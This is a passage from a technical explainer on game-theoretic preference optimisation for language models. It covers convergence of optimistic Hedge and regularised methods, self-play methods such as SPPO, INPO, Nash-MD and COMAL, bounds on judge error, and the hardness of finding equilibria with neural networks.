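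| 4 | The steps shrink to zero, and any limit point is an equilibrium | Convex strategy sets: each step projects back onto the set |
| 5 | Taking that limit point as z* in line 3 shows that the whole sequence converges to it | None beyond lines 1 to 4 |

Line 1 also explains the circling. When the equilibrium gives every answer some probability, the expression equals zero, so the payoff gradient is at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium. A plain gradient step therefore moves the players slightly further from the equilibrium.

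Line 4 is harder to prove for optimistic Hedge. A gradient method slows down only near an equilibrium, but Hedge multiplies probabilities, so it also barely changes an answer's probability when that probability is close to zero, even if the answer is winning. Orabona proves, with help from ChatGPT on the key lemma, that optimistic Hedge with η < 1/(3L) converges to an equilibrium from any start that gives every answer some probability, even if the game has many equilibria. The theorem gives no convergence rate. In the three-answer game, the limit on η is 1.11.

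### Pulling towards a reference strategy

Regularisation changes the payoffs instead of forecasting them. Each player pays a penalty of α times the relative entropy from its strategy to a fixed reference ρ. In magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues proposed in 2022, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = the x that maximises η⟨x, uₜ⟩ − ηα D(x, ρ) − D(x, xₜ)

Solving it as for Hedge gives

xₜ₊₁(i) is proportional to [xₜ(i) ρ(i)^(ηα) exp(η uₜ(i))]^(1/(1+ηα))

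Let x_α be the equilibrium of the game with the penalty. In continuous time, with one policy playing itself,

dD(x_α, x)/dt = −α (D(x_α, x) + D(x, x_α))

The two players' payoffs in the game are opposed, so they cancel in this expression and only the penalty remains. The relative entropy to x_α therefore falls at least as fast as exp(−αt). In discrete rounds, Hedge also drifts outward by order η² per round while the penalty pulls it back by order ηα, so η has to be small compared with α.

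The strategy converges to x_α, however, not to the equilibrium of the original game. In the three-answer game with a uniform reference and α = 0.1, x_α puts 43% on a, 15% on b and 42% on c, while the true equilibrium puts 29%, 14% and 57%. The exploitability of x_α in the original game is 0.017. Lowering α to 0.01 changes the mix to 31%, 13% and 56% and reduces the exploitability to 0.004, but makes the guaranteed convergence ten times slower.

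Any answer i can gain at most α ln(1/ρ(i)) against x_α. For the good 100-token answer in the previous section, the logarithm was 69, so this bound guarantees a gain below 0.05 only if α is below about 0.0007.

Moving the reference to x_α once play has settled there, and then repeating the process, removes the error. Each move is the same as the update that uses the payoffs of the next strategy, with 1/α in place of η, so it lowers the relative entropy to the true equilibrium. The moves can stop only where the players have no reason to leave the reference, so the reference is then an equilibrium of the original game. With α = 0.1, the first move in the three-answer game lowers the relative entropy from 0.143 to 0.054, and each later move near the equilibrium cuts it by about half. The argument assumes that each regularised game is solved exactly before the reference moves.

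### How fast the latest strategy converges

Cai and colleagues (2025) collect the known rates for gradient and regularised methods, and the table adds the results for optimistic Hedge. All of these results assume that the players observe exact payoffs for every answer.

| Method | Duality gap of the latest strategies after T rounds | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic gradient, extragradient | Order 1/√T | Small constant step; the bound grows polynomially with the number of answers |
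| Accelerated versions of both | Order 1/T | Same dependence on the number of answers |
| Regularised extragradient, fixed reference | Order (ln T)/T | α tuned to a T known in advance; covers only the final round |
| Regularised, with α shrinking over time | Order T^(−1/4), up to logarithms | None on T; holds in every round |
| Optimistic Hedge | Tends to zero, with no rate that covers all games | Constant step below 1/(3L) |
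| Optimistic Hedge, some equilibrium uses every answer | Shrinks exponentially after an initial phase | Symmetric game; speed depends on the game |

The gradient guarantees are not useful for language models because their bounds grow polynomially with the number of possible answers. With 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible answers, even the square root of that number is too large for a useful bound, whereas the bound for Hedge's average depends on the natural logarithm, 1,082. Cai and colleagues also point out that a guarantee for a single final round known in advance is less impressive than it looks, because a player could run any no-regret algorithm for T − 1 rounds and play the average in round T.

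The table's last row comes from *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Its theorem covers the three-answer game, where the equilibrium uses all three answers. It doesn't cover a game with an answer that no equilibrium uses, and for a language model, almost any string of gibberish would be such an answer.

### Why optimistic Hedge can be arbitrarily slow

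The missing rate for optimistic Hedge isn't a weakness of the existing proofs. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, construct a game with two answers per player and a small number δ. Written as the first player's chance of winning, it is:

| First player's answer | against left | against right |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.5 − δ | 0.5 |
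| risky | 1 | 0 |

With δ = 0.01, the equilibrium has the first player choose safe 99% of the time and the second player choose left just under half the time. From uniform mixes, play goes through these stages:

1. The second player shifts towards right, which always beats risky, and the first player shifts towards safe.
2. Once the first player almost always chooses safe, left earns the second player at most δ more per round than right. Getting back to an even mix takes on the order of 1/δ rounds. All that time safe outscores risky, and Hedge adds every round's difference to safe's running total.
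3. When left passes one half, risky becomes the better answer. But safe's accumulated lead takes on the order of 1/δ more rounds to cancel, and the second player keeps moving towards left. By the end of this stage the duality gap exceeds a constant that doesn't depend on δ.

Since δ can be arbitrarily small, no bound that depends only on the number of answers and rounds can shrink to zero for every game. In a simulation with δ = 0.01, the probability of risky fell to about e⁻⁵⁰, and the simulation needed 1,000 digits of precision to track it. A learner that relied on samples would never sample risky at that point, so it couldn't detect that risky had started to win.

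The optimistic gradient method avoids this problem because its projection stops a probability at zero and discards any further decrease, so the probability starts to rise almost at once when the payoffs change sign. The lower bound covers constant step sizes, and the paper conjectures that varying the step wouldn't help.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues explain why convergence is slow in games whose only equilibrium uses every answer. If the step size η is small enough, each round of optimistic Hedge lowers the relative entropy by between 1/20 and 5/4 times η² times the variance of the payoffs under the current strategies. When a player almost always gives the same answer, its payoffs have almost no variance, so progress nearly stops. Their guaranteed rate depends exponentially on 1/δ, where δ is now the smallest equilibrium probability, and they construct games where this dependence is unavoidable.

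The guarantee can be very loose in milder games. In the three-answer game with the largest allowed step, about 0.007, it guarantees only that the relative entropy will halve within around 3 × 10¹⁹ rounds, whereas a direct calculation near the equilibrium gives about a million.

A developer who could measure exploitability might keep the best copy from a run instead of the last. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that in every game with two answers per player, the best of T rounds of optimistic Hedge has a duality gap of at most order √(ln T / T). They also show that for any number of rounds, there is a game in which every strategy pair is far from the equilibrium in total variation, so the best copy can be hard to exploit without resembling the equilibrium.

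### Playing the average

The 2025 paper by Cai and colleagues gets around the lower bound by making the average the latest strategy. Each player runs optimistic Hedge internally and plays the running average of the strategies that it produces. Let ūₜ be the payoffs that the player observes against the opponent's running average. Payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, so the player can recover what its internal strategy would have faced in round t:

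uₜ = t ūₜ − (t − 1) ūₜ₋₁

The algorithm passes uₜ to the internal copy of optimistic Hedge, which then behaves exactly as if both players had played their internal strategies. The strategies actually played have the same guarantee as the average. With η = ½, their duality gap is at most 4 ln n / T in every round T, and the algorithm doesn't need to know T in advance. This is the (log d)/T rate, where d is the number of answers.

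Each player has to observe the exact payoff of every answer, and both have to run the algorithm. The recovery formula also magnifies errors. In round 1,000, errors of 0.001 in the observed payoffs can make the recovered payoff wrong by 2, although real payoffs lie between −½ and ½. If the judge's preference for one answer shifted by 0.01 just before that round, the recovered payoff would shift by 10.

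When players see only the result of the answers they draw, the sampling scheme described in the previous section slows the rate to order d^(1/5) T^(−1/5), up to logarithms. Perturbed mirror-descent methods also slow down when payoffs are noisy. Cai and colleagues cite a rate of T^(−1/10) for them, since improved to T^(−1/7). At the improved rate, ignoring constants, reaching a duality gap of 0.05 takes about 1.3 billion rounds.

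A developer who runs both sides of self-play sees the opponent's answers, which should help. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) uses these answers to estimate the entries of the payoff matrix directly. The error bound is larger for pairs of answers that the players choose less often, so rare answers remain poorly measured.

The reduction also does not solve the practical problem of averaging. A language model would have to reproduce the average of all its past policies in every round of training, instead of once at the end.

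## Why can one model play itself when the judge is fixed?

If a fixed judge treats both players alike, a second model would learn the same thing as the first, so a developer can train one model against a copy of itself. But the proofs cover exact updates to a table of probabilities, whereas real training updates a neural network using a few sampled answers, often with a trained model as the judge.

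### The preference game

Let p(i, j) be the probability that the judge prefers answer i to answer j. The judge is antisymmetric if, for every pair of answers,

p(i, j) + p(j, i) = 1

The name comes from the zero-sum version of the game, where the payoff is p − ½ and swapping the two answers flips its sign, so u(x, y) = −u(y, x) for any two policies. A judge whose verdict depends on which answer it reads first breaks this condition, but a developer can restore it by asking the judge about each pair in both orders and averaging the results. The judge can even be a frozen copy of the model in training, as long as p(i, j) is the same in every round of each prompt's separate game.

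The more common approach fits a reward model, which scores each answer so that differences in score match the judge's preferences as closely as possible. In the three-answer game, if the data compare every pair equally often, a gets the highest score because it has the highest average win rate. A policy that only maximises the score always plays a, which loses to c 60% of the time. Swamy and colleagues construct a similar game in which a policy trained on a reward model fails to reach the equilibrium, however strongly it is penalised for moving away from a uniform reference policy. They prove the same for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

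### One learner instead of two

Suppose two learners do play the preference game, starting from the same policy x₁ and using the same update rule.

1. In the first round, answer i earns the first learner u(i, x₁). It earns the second learner −u(x₁, i), because the second gains what the first loses. By antisymmetry, these two payoffs are equal.
2. Both learners now have the same policy and the same payoffs, so the same rule takes both to the same x₂.
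3. The argument repeats in every later round, so the two policies never differ.

If the rule makes random choices, the learners must also share their random numbers. The second learner is then redundant. Swamy and colleagues conclude that the regret bound for the average policy holds for a single copy of any no-regret algorithm playing against its own current policy. This also saves the memory a second model would need.

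The first step would fail for an attacker and a defender, whose actions and payoffs differ.

Swamy and colleagues extend the theorem to a learner that sees only verdicts on answers sampled from a finite set, with an error of order 1/√T up to logarithmic factors. The learner divides each verdict by the probability of having drawn the answer, and sometimes picks an answer at random. One verdict can update both answers, since a win for one is a loss for the other. Dividing by a tiny probability makes the estimates for rarely drawn answers very noisy.

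### Holding the opponent still

A policy's win rate against itself is always 50%, so a developer can't train a model by maximising it directly. Let θ be one of the model's weights. If a change in θ moves both players, then

du(x, x)/dθ = ⟨dx/dθ, u(·, x)⟩ − ⟨dx/dθ, u(·, x)⟩ = 0

Here u(·, x) lists every answer's payoff against x. The first term is what the learner gains from its own change, and the second is what it loses because its opponent changes in the same way. Self-play training keeps only the first term by treating the opponent as a frozen copy with no gradient. After each update, the developer copies the new weights to the opponent and repeats.

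Suppose both players use the uniform mix in the three-answer game. If the learner moves one percentage point of probability from b to a, it wins 50.17% of the time against the frozen copy. If the copy made the same change, the win rate would stay at 50%. If a developer mistakenly included both terms when training on sampled answers, the updates would average zero and the policy would only drift at random.

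The opponent's policy therefore stays fixed during each update and changes only between updates, as the regret proof requires. Swamy and colleagues also allow the developer to keep the policy fixed while human raters label a batch of comparisons, provided the batches grow more slowly than √T.

Their experiments used simulated control tasks, not language models. In one, a four-legged robot moved around a plane, and the judge compared two runs at a time. It preferred the run that ended in the 45-degree slice just ahead of the other's or, if both ended in the same slice, the one that ended farther out. These preferences run in a circle, and during training the robot's final position moved in full circles. The average policy over training matched the equilibrium, which spreads the robot's final positions evenly over the slices, but the latest policy kept changing.

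### How the methods update the policy

A developer can't apply the Hedge update directly to a network, whose probabilities all depend on the same weights, but training on a suitable loss can approximate it. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, show that many existing losses do this. For instance, the method IPO draws two answers from the current policy xₜ, has the judge pick a winner w and a loser l, and trains the new policy x to minimise

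(ln[x(w)/xₜ(w)] − ln[x(l)/xₜ(l)] − η/2)²

For a single pair i and j, the average loss is smallest when the two log ratios differ by η(p(i, j) − ½). With circular preferences, no policy can achieve this for every pair. The least-squares solution gives each answer a log ratio equal to η times its average payoff against xₜ, plus a constant. This is the Hedge update. Iterative IPO repeats this step with fresh samples.

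Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO; Wu et al., 2024) estimates each answer's win rate against other samples, then fits ln[x(i)/xₜ(i)] to η(win rate − ½). This leaves out the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, so SPPO only approximates Hedge. Its convergence guarantee covers the average policy.

Other methods add the penalty of strength α described in the previous section, usually with the model before self-play as the reference ρ. Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) uses the update

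xₜ₊₁(i) is proportional to xₜ(i)^(1−ηα) ρ(i)^(ηα) exp(η u(i, xₜ))

Liu and colleagues prove that if the step size η is at most α/(α² + 0.5), each exact update multiplies the relative entropy to the regularised equilibrium x_α by at most 1 − ηα/2. With α = 0.1 and the largest allowed step, the relative entropy halves in about 70 updates or fewer.

Nash-MD, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, differs in its opponent. It first blends the current policy with the reference, giving a policy m proportional to xₜ^(1−ηα) ρ^(ηα), and then takes a Hedge step from m using payoffs against m. Three facts give its rate:

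- The blend satisfies D(x_α, m) ≤ (1 − ηα) D(x_α, xₜ) + ηα[D(x_α, ρ) − D(m, ρ)].
- Since x_α is the equilibrium of the penalised game, its payoff against m is at least α[D(x_α, ρ) − D(m, ρ)].
- The Hedge step subtracts η times that payoff from the relative entropy and, by Hoeffding's inequality, adds at most η²/8.

The terms in square brackets cancel, leaving

D(x_α, xₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ηα) D(x_α, xₜ) + η²/8

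Chen and colleagues describe Nash-MD's convergence as linear, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. With a constant step size, the bound on the error shrinks this way only until it reaches a floor of η/(8α). A step size that falls as 2/(α(t + 2)) removes the floor and limits the relative entropy to 1/(2α²T) after T rounds.

INPO and Nash-MD converge only to the regularised equilibrium. Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) and COMAL reach an equilibrium of the original game by moving the reference each time play settles. Liu and colleagues prove that COMAL converges for any positive α, so the penalty doesn't have to shrink.

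ONPO applies optimistic mirror descent to preferences, and EGPO applies the extragradient method. The table combines these results with the rates for SPPO, MPO, ONPO and EGPO from Chen and colleagues' comparison. All the rates assume exact payoffs for every answer.

| Method | Average or last iterate | Original or regularised game | Rate | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge in self-play, SPPO | Average | Original | Duality gap of order 1/√T | SPPO must fully minimise a loss in each round |
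| Nash-MD | Last | Regularised | Relative entropy of order 1/T | Shrinking step |
| INPO | Last | Regularised | Exponential | η at most α/(α² + 0.5); each loss fully minimised |
| MPO | Last | Original | Duality gap of order 1/√T | Each loss fully minimised |
| COMAL | Last | Original | No rate proved | Each regularised game solved exactly; some equilibrium uses every answer the starting model can give |
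| ONPO | Average | Original | Duality gap of order 1/T | Each loss fully minimised |
| EGPO | Last | Original, approached through a small penalty | Duality gap of order 1/T | Penalty chosen to suit the target error |
| Optimistic Hedge | Last | Original | Exponential after an initial phase | Some equilibrium uses every answer; small constant step |

Equilibria normally assign zero probability to gibberish, so the assumptions in the COMAL and optimistic Hedge rows fail for a language model unless the developer restricts the game to a smaller set of answers.

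### The linear rate of December 2025

Chen and colleagues proved the exponential rate in the table's last row. Let L be the largest distance of any preference from one half, and let δ be the smallest probability in the equilibrium x* that the method approaches. For a step η below 1/(2L), there is an initial phase of T₀ rounds, after which

D(x*, xₜ) ≤ δ exp(−c η² δ³ κ² (t − T₀) / (1 − 4η²L²))

The theorem doesn't specify the constant c. The number κ measures how strongly the payoffs push a policy that is not at equilibrium. It is the smallest possible ratio of the largest payoff against a policy, positive or negative, to the policy's distance from equilibrium.

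An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues (2020) required a unique equilibrium, and its rate contained the factor exp(−3 ln n / δ) for n answers. In the three-answer game, this factor is about 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 0.003 for δ³. Chen and colleagues allow many equilibria and show that the method finds the one closest to the starting policy in relative entropy, so training from a uniform start leads to the most random equilibrium.

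The proof needs every answer to appear in some equilibrium because of how it handles rare answers. A policy can get close to equilibrium among the answers it currently uses even though an answer it rarely uses would beat it. The rare answer's probability then has to grow back, which takes about −ln(p)/(ηr), where p is its probability and r is its payoff. If the equilibrium gives every answer some probability, the proof can bound this time. An answer that no equilibrium uses can keep getting rarer, so the bound no longer holds.

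The bound on the length of the initial phase can be very large. Leaving out constants, its formula gives about 1.5 million rounds for the three-answer game with η = 1, although exploitability falls to a tenth of its value in about 400. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that neither phase has a tight bound. The formula also contains the factor n²/δ⁶. Because the smallest of n probabilities is at most 1/n, this factor is at least n⁸, or 10²⁴ for 1,000 answers.

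They tested the method on random preference matrices, with 10 answers for a tabular policy and 100 for a small network. The tabular policy's duality gap fell exponentially. The network also did better with optimistic Hedge than with the alternatives, and the regularised methods stalled at a level set by their penalty. SPPO, MPO and ONPO, which minimise a loss in every round, failed to converge with 10 gradient steps per round.

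The team lacked the computing resources to test a language model. The team's loss function also draws pairs uniformly from all possible answers so that every answer gets its full update. For a language model, nearly all of those pairs would be gibberish.

### COMAL's experiments

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on a game with three answers, a, b and c. The judge prefers b to a 90% of the time, c to b 90% and a to c 80%, so the equilibrium probabilities of a, b and c are 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. All the methods started from probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%.

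Iterative IPO and SPPO cycled, as the theory of Hedge predicts. Iterative DPO jumped between policies that almost always gave the same answer. Each round of training settled on one answer, and the next round's comparisons favoured whichever answer beat it. INPO converged to the equilibrium of the regularised game, and only COMAL reached the true equilibrium. The experiment used three answers and plenty of samples per round, so every update was close to exact. It therefore confirms the theorems more than it tests whether they carry over to language models.

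The language-model experiment started from Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion weights. In each iteration, the current model wrote five answers to each of about 10,000 instructions. A separate judge model with 8 billion weights compared the answers, and training used the best and worst of the five. The runs lasted up to 42 iterations, or seven passes through the full set of instructions. The same judge then scored the models' answers to instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test set.

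COMAL's best checkpoint won 74.5% of comparisons with the starting model, 70.6% with DPO, 68.8% with IPO and 55.9% with iterative IPO. It won 55.2% against INPO with strong regularisation and 51.3% against INPO with weak regularisation. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, and 51.3% is not clearly above 50%.

The comparison with weakly regularised INPO doesn't isolate the effect of moving the reference. COMAL shared the INPO run's first two passes and moved the reference at the start of the third, but the team also cut the step size from 500 to 100 to make training more stable. COMAL then kept improving until the sixth pass, while INPO's win rates began to fall after the fifth.

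These step sizes are far larger than INPO's guarantee allows. It requires η to be at most about 2α, and with η = 500 the penalty α was about 0.0007, so the step was some 375,000 times too large. In the three-answer game, a single exact update of that size from the uniform mix would put almost all the probability on a. The language model presumably avoided such jumps because each iteration made only three passes over its data at a low learning rate, stopping long before the loss reached its minimum. The proof also assumes that both answers are drawn independently from the policy, whereas training used the best and worst of five.

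The ICLR 2026 version of *COMAL* reports larger margins with larger models. COMAL won more than 60.2% of comparisons against every other method with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and more than 56.8% with Qwen2.5-7B. These results cover only the opponents tested, so they don't measure exploitability.

### When the fixed judge is wrong

Training against a judge can only reduce exploitability according to that judge. Let p be the preferences that the developer cares about, such as those of the model's users, and let p̂ be the judge's. If the two never differ by more than ε, then for any answer i and policy x

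p(i, x) ≤ p̂(i, x) + ε

The policy's exploitability under p is therefore at most ε higher than under p̂. The general regret bound allowed for 2ε because the estimate of the policy's own payoff could also be wrong. But if both sets of preferences are antisymmetric, a policy's payoff against itself is one half under each of them. A judge that is off by up to 0.02 then adds at most 0.02 to exploitability, rather than the 0.04 allowed by the general bound.

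A developer can't check every pair of answers, though, and can only measure the judge's average error on a sample. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, take ε to be the root-mean-square error over pairs of answers drawn from a base policy x₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the judge's error in the win rate of policy z against policy x is then at most

ε √(C(z) C(x)), where C(x) = Σᵢ x(i)² / x₀(i)

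C(x) is the coverage of x. It equals 1 when x is the base policy x₀ and grows as x puts more probability on answers that the base policy rarely gives. For a policy that always gives answer i, it is 1/x₀(i).

In the three-answer game with a uniform base policy, the equilibrium has a coverage of 1.29 and each single answer has a coverage of 3. With ε = 0.02, the judge's error about any answer's win rate against the equilibrium is at most 0.039. If the base policy gave c only 1% of the time and split the rest evenly, the same formula would give a bound for c above 1, the largest possible error, so it would not limit the error at all. Self-play tends to make this problem worse because it moves the policy away from the answers on which the developer measured the judge.

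The worst case in Hosseini and colleagues' bounds is C, the largest coverage of any policy, which equals 1 divided by the base policy's smallest probability for any answer. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid an error of order εC. Suppose the base policy gives ten answers equally often, and according to the judge the first narrowly beats each of the others. With ε = 0.02, the judge could be wrong by 0.14 about the first answer against the second and right about everything else, so the second answer could be the true winner. An algorithm with access only to the judge's preferences can't determine whether it is. The best it can do is split its probability between the two, which leaves a duality gap of 0.07.

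### Solving the game over sampled answers

The same paper, from September 2026, solves the preference game without training the model. Its Best-of-Nash method does this for each prompt:

1. Sample N answers from the base model.
2. Ask the judge about every pair and fill in an N-by-N payoff matrix, setting p̂(j, i) = 1 − p̂(i, j).
3. Compute an equilibrium of this small game by linear programming.
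4. Draw the reply from the equilibrium.

A second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with optimistic mirror descent and returns the average strategy. This average is a list of N numbers, which avoids the difficulty of averaging strategies represented by a network. The updates are exact for the sampled game, so the theorems on learning in games apply directly.

The remaining errors come from the judge and from answers that the sample misses. With N ≥ 4C ln(2/ε) samples, the duality gap is at most 3εC for Best-of-Nash and, with suitable settings, at most 5εC for Nash Mirror Descent. For three equally likely answers (C = 3) and ε = 0.02, 56 samples guarantee a gap of at most 0.18 for Best-of-Nash and 0.30 for Nash Mirror Descent.

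Rare answers make the guarantee much weaker. If c has a probability of 1% in the three-answer game, 64 samples miss it 53% of the time. When they miss it, Best-of-Nash almost always plays a, because a beats b. Otherwise, it finds the true equilibrium. Overall, c beats the method about 55% of the time, even with a perfect judge. If a language model's rarest answer had a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is high for a long answer, the theorem would require more than 10³¹ samples.

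Hosseini and colleagues tested both methods with 64 answers per prompt, which takes 2,016 comparisons. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote the answers, and another model of the same size judged them. A third model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each reply with a reference answer from the dataset in both orders. If the two results disagreed, the comparison counted as a draw, which scores half a win.

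| Dataset | Base model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback (following instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

On TLDR, both methods roughly matched a version of the model trained with DPO, and a judge with only 0.4 billion weights gave similar results. Because a different model did the scoring, the gains are less likely to come only from quirks of the first judge. Each dataset contributed just 100 prompts, so small differences, such as those between the two methods, could be chance. The scores also compare the policy's answers with one fixed reference answer per prompt, so they can improve without the policy becoming harder to exploit.

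## What is lost when a neural network produces the strategy?

The convergence proofs so far assume that each player can adjust its probabilities directly. Training a network adjusts only its weights, which determine the probabilities. The payoff is still linear in the probabilities, but it usually isn't concave in the weights, so training can settle on a policy that is easy to beat.

### A network with one weight

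Take the three-answer game and leave out c. The judge prefers a to b 90% of the time, so at the only equilibrium both players always play a. Suppose a network has a single weight w between 0 and 5, and plays a with probability

p(w) = w(3 − w)² / 20

This probability rises from 0 at w = 0 to 0.2 at w = 1, falls back to 0 at w = 3, and then climbs to 1 at w = 5.

Against an opponent who always plays b, the network wins 58% of the time with w = 1 and 90% with w = 5. An even blend of those two policies plays action a 60% of the time and wins 74%, halfway between the two win rates. Averaging the weights gives w = 3, which never plays a and wins only 50%. The payoff is therefore neither concave nor quasi-concave in w, so even the weaker premise of Sion's minimax theorem fails.

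This network can produce every mix of a and b, including the 60% blend (at w ≈ 4.61), so the set of available policies is convex and the minimax theorem still applies. But training searches that set by changing w, and this search can fail. If the network plays a copy of itself and follows the payoff gradient from any w below 3, it ends at w = 1. Training stops there because a small change in w in either direction makes a less likely. The network then plays b 80% of the time, and an opponent who always plays a beats it 82% of the time.

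Other networks can't produce every mix of answers, which may leave the game without an equilibrium. Suppose a network could mix any two answers in the full three-answer game but never all three. It could still reply with any single answer, so an equilibrium policy must not lose on average to any of them. Only the mix of 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7 meets that condition, and the network can't produce it because it uses all three answers.

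### First-order equilibria

Let π(θ) be the policy that a network produces with weights θ. If the players have weights θ and φ, the first player's payoff is

f(θ, φ) = u(π(θ), π(φ))

Researchers who study such games usually settle for a weaker goal than a Nash equilibrium. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, call a pair of weights an ε-first-order Nash equilibrium if

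- ⟨θ′ − θ, ∇_θ f(θ, φ)⟩ ≤ ε for every allowed θ′
- ⟨φ′ − φ, ∇_φ f(θ, φ)⟩ ≥ −ε for every allowed φ′

When ε = 0, neither player can improve its payoff, to first order, by moving its weights in any allowed direction. If both players take a gradient step from such a pair of weights and project back onto the allowed weights, the pair does not change.

If the weights range over a compact convex set and f is smooth, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one first-order equilibrium exists. When f is concave in θ and convex in φ, every first-order equilibrium is also a true equilibrium, because a concave function never rises above its tangent. Without concavity, a first-order equilibrium can be far from a true one. In the example, two copies with w = 1 form an exact first-order equilibrium, although each has an exploitability of 0.32.

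### Why these points are hard to find

Minimizing an ordinary training loss is manageable if a stationary point is good enough. Gradient descent finds an ε-approximate stationary point in on the order of 1/ε² steps, even if the loss isn't convex, because each step lowers the loss. Gradient descent-ascent, in which two opposed players both follow their gradients, has no such quantity that falls at every step, as Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) point out in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*.

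The hardness results for games use a class of search problems called PPAD. A problem is in PPAD if it reduces to finding another end of a path in an enormous directed graph, given one end and a rule for computing each node's neighbours. Another end always exists, but following the path to it can take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, where the players' payoffs needn't be opposed, is PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD. Most researchers expect that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for PPAD-complete problems.

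Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that finding first-order equilibria is PPAD-hard under joint constraints, where one player's choice limits what the other may choose. Their proof depends on these constraints. With them, the problem remains PPAD-hard even when the payoff is nonconvex for only one player, although known algorithms solve that case in polynomial time if the players choose independently.

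Anagnostides and colleagues removed the joint constraints but required both players to use the same strategy. They consider payoffs that change sign when the players swap strategies, as in the preference game. Finding a symmetric first-order equilibrium is then PPAD-complete, even if the payoff is quadratic. Their proof starts from any symmetric two-player game, opposed or not, with payoff matrix R. It splits R into a symmetric part A = (R + Rᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part C = (R − Rᵀ)/2, and builds a zero-sum game in which the first player receives

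h(x, y) = ½⟨x, Ax⟩ − ½⟨y, Ay⟩ + ⟨x, Cy⟩

When both players use x, the first player's gradient is Ax + Cx = Rx. Its entries are the payoffs of each action against x in the original game. So x is a symmetric first-order equilibrium of the new game exactly when it is a best response to itself in the original game, and finding such an x is PPAD-hard.

The formula also shows why the result doesn't affect symmetric matrix games played directly over probabilities. If the original game is zero-sum, R is antisymmetric and A is zero. Only ⟨x, Ry⟩ remains, which is linear in each player's strategy, so linear programming solves the game and the learning rules in the earlier sections keep their guarantees. A causes the difficulty by making a player's payoff nonlinear in its own strategy.

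### When both players run the same algorithm

If both players train with the same deterministic algorithm from the same starting point, and each observes only its own gradients, antisymmetry keeps their strategies equal in every round, as in the preference game. Any equilibrium they reach is therefore symmetric.

Unless PPAD equals P, no algorithm of this kind can always come within 1/nᶜ of a first-order equilibrium in polynomial time, where n is the number of dimensions and c is a positive constant, because it would then solve a PPAD-complete problem. The result covers simultaneous gradient descent-ascent, the extragradient and optimistic gradient methods, and optimistic Hedge. It doesn't cover alternating updates, in which one player moves and the other responds to the new strategy, because the players' strategies then differ.

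A network that plays its own copy is in much the same position. The symmetry that makes a second learner redundant also limits training to symmetric pairs, which are the hard kind to find. Real training adds sampling noise, which the theorem doesn't cover, but the resulting pair is still symmetric.

The hard cases include some simple ways of producing a policy. Anagnostides and colleagues prove the same hardness for symmetric games between two teams of three, where teammates share a payoff but randomise independently. A model that chose three parts of its answer independently and played a copy of itself would be playing such a game. A language model is more flexible because each token can depend on the earlier ones, but it can't set the probability of every answer separately.

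Training two separate networks doesn't avoid the problem. Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved in February 2026 that finding any first-order equilibrium, symmetric or not, is PPAD-hard even when the players choose independently. In May, *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) showed, without relying on PPAD, that any method that learns about the game only by querying payoffs and gradients needs a number of queries exponential in the dimension, even when ε shrinks only polynomially.

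Two papers from June 2026 showed that the PPAD result holds even for quadratic payoffs. One of them, *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* by Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), also covers games between two teams of two players.

These are worst-case results, and the games in the proofs encode logic circuits and have little in common with preferences over summaries or chat replies. The results rule out a general guarantee for gradient methods, but a particular network may still train well. A guarantee for networks needs further assumptions about how the weights determine the policy.

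### Hidden convex-concave games

One such assumption is that the game would be easy if the players could choose their strategies directly. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2021) defines a game as hidden convex-concave if a smooth map turns each player's weights into inputs to a convex-concave game. The preference game fits this definition, with the network as the map.

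One convergence result covers gradient descent-ascent in continuous time and assumes that a separate set of weights controls each output. If the hidden game is strictly convex for one player or strictly concave for the other, play converges to its equilibrium from any safe start. A start is safe if the weights can reach the equilibrium without crossing a point where the map from weights to outputs is flat. In the one-weight example, a start between 3 and 5 leads to the equilibrium, but one below 3 can't get past the flat point at w = 3.

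When the hidden payoff is linear in each player's strategy, as in the preference game, play can circle the equilibrium as it does under the replicator equation. Adding a small penalty restores convergence, but to an equilibrium of a slightly altered game.

Requiring separate weights for each output rules out softmax, the standard final step that turns a network's scores into probabilities, because raising one answer's score lowers the probability of all the others. *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium* (Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2023) drops that restriction. Its hidden games are monotone, a condition that includes convex-concave games and extends to more than two players. Its method also corrects the gradient for the effect of the map from weights to strategy.

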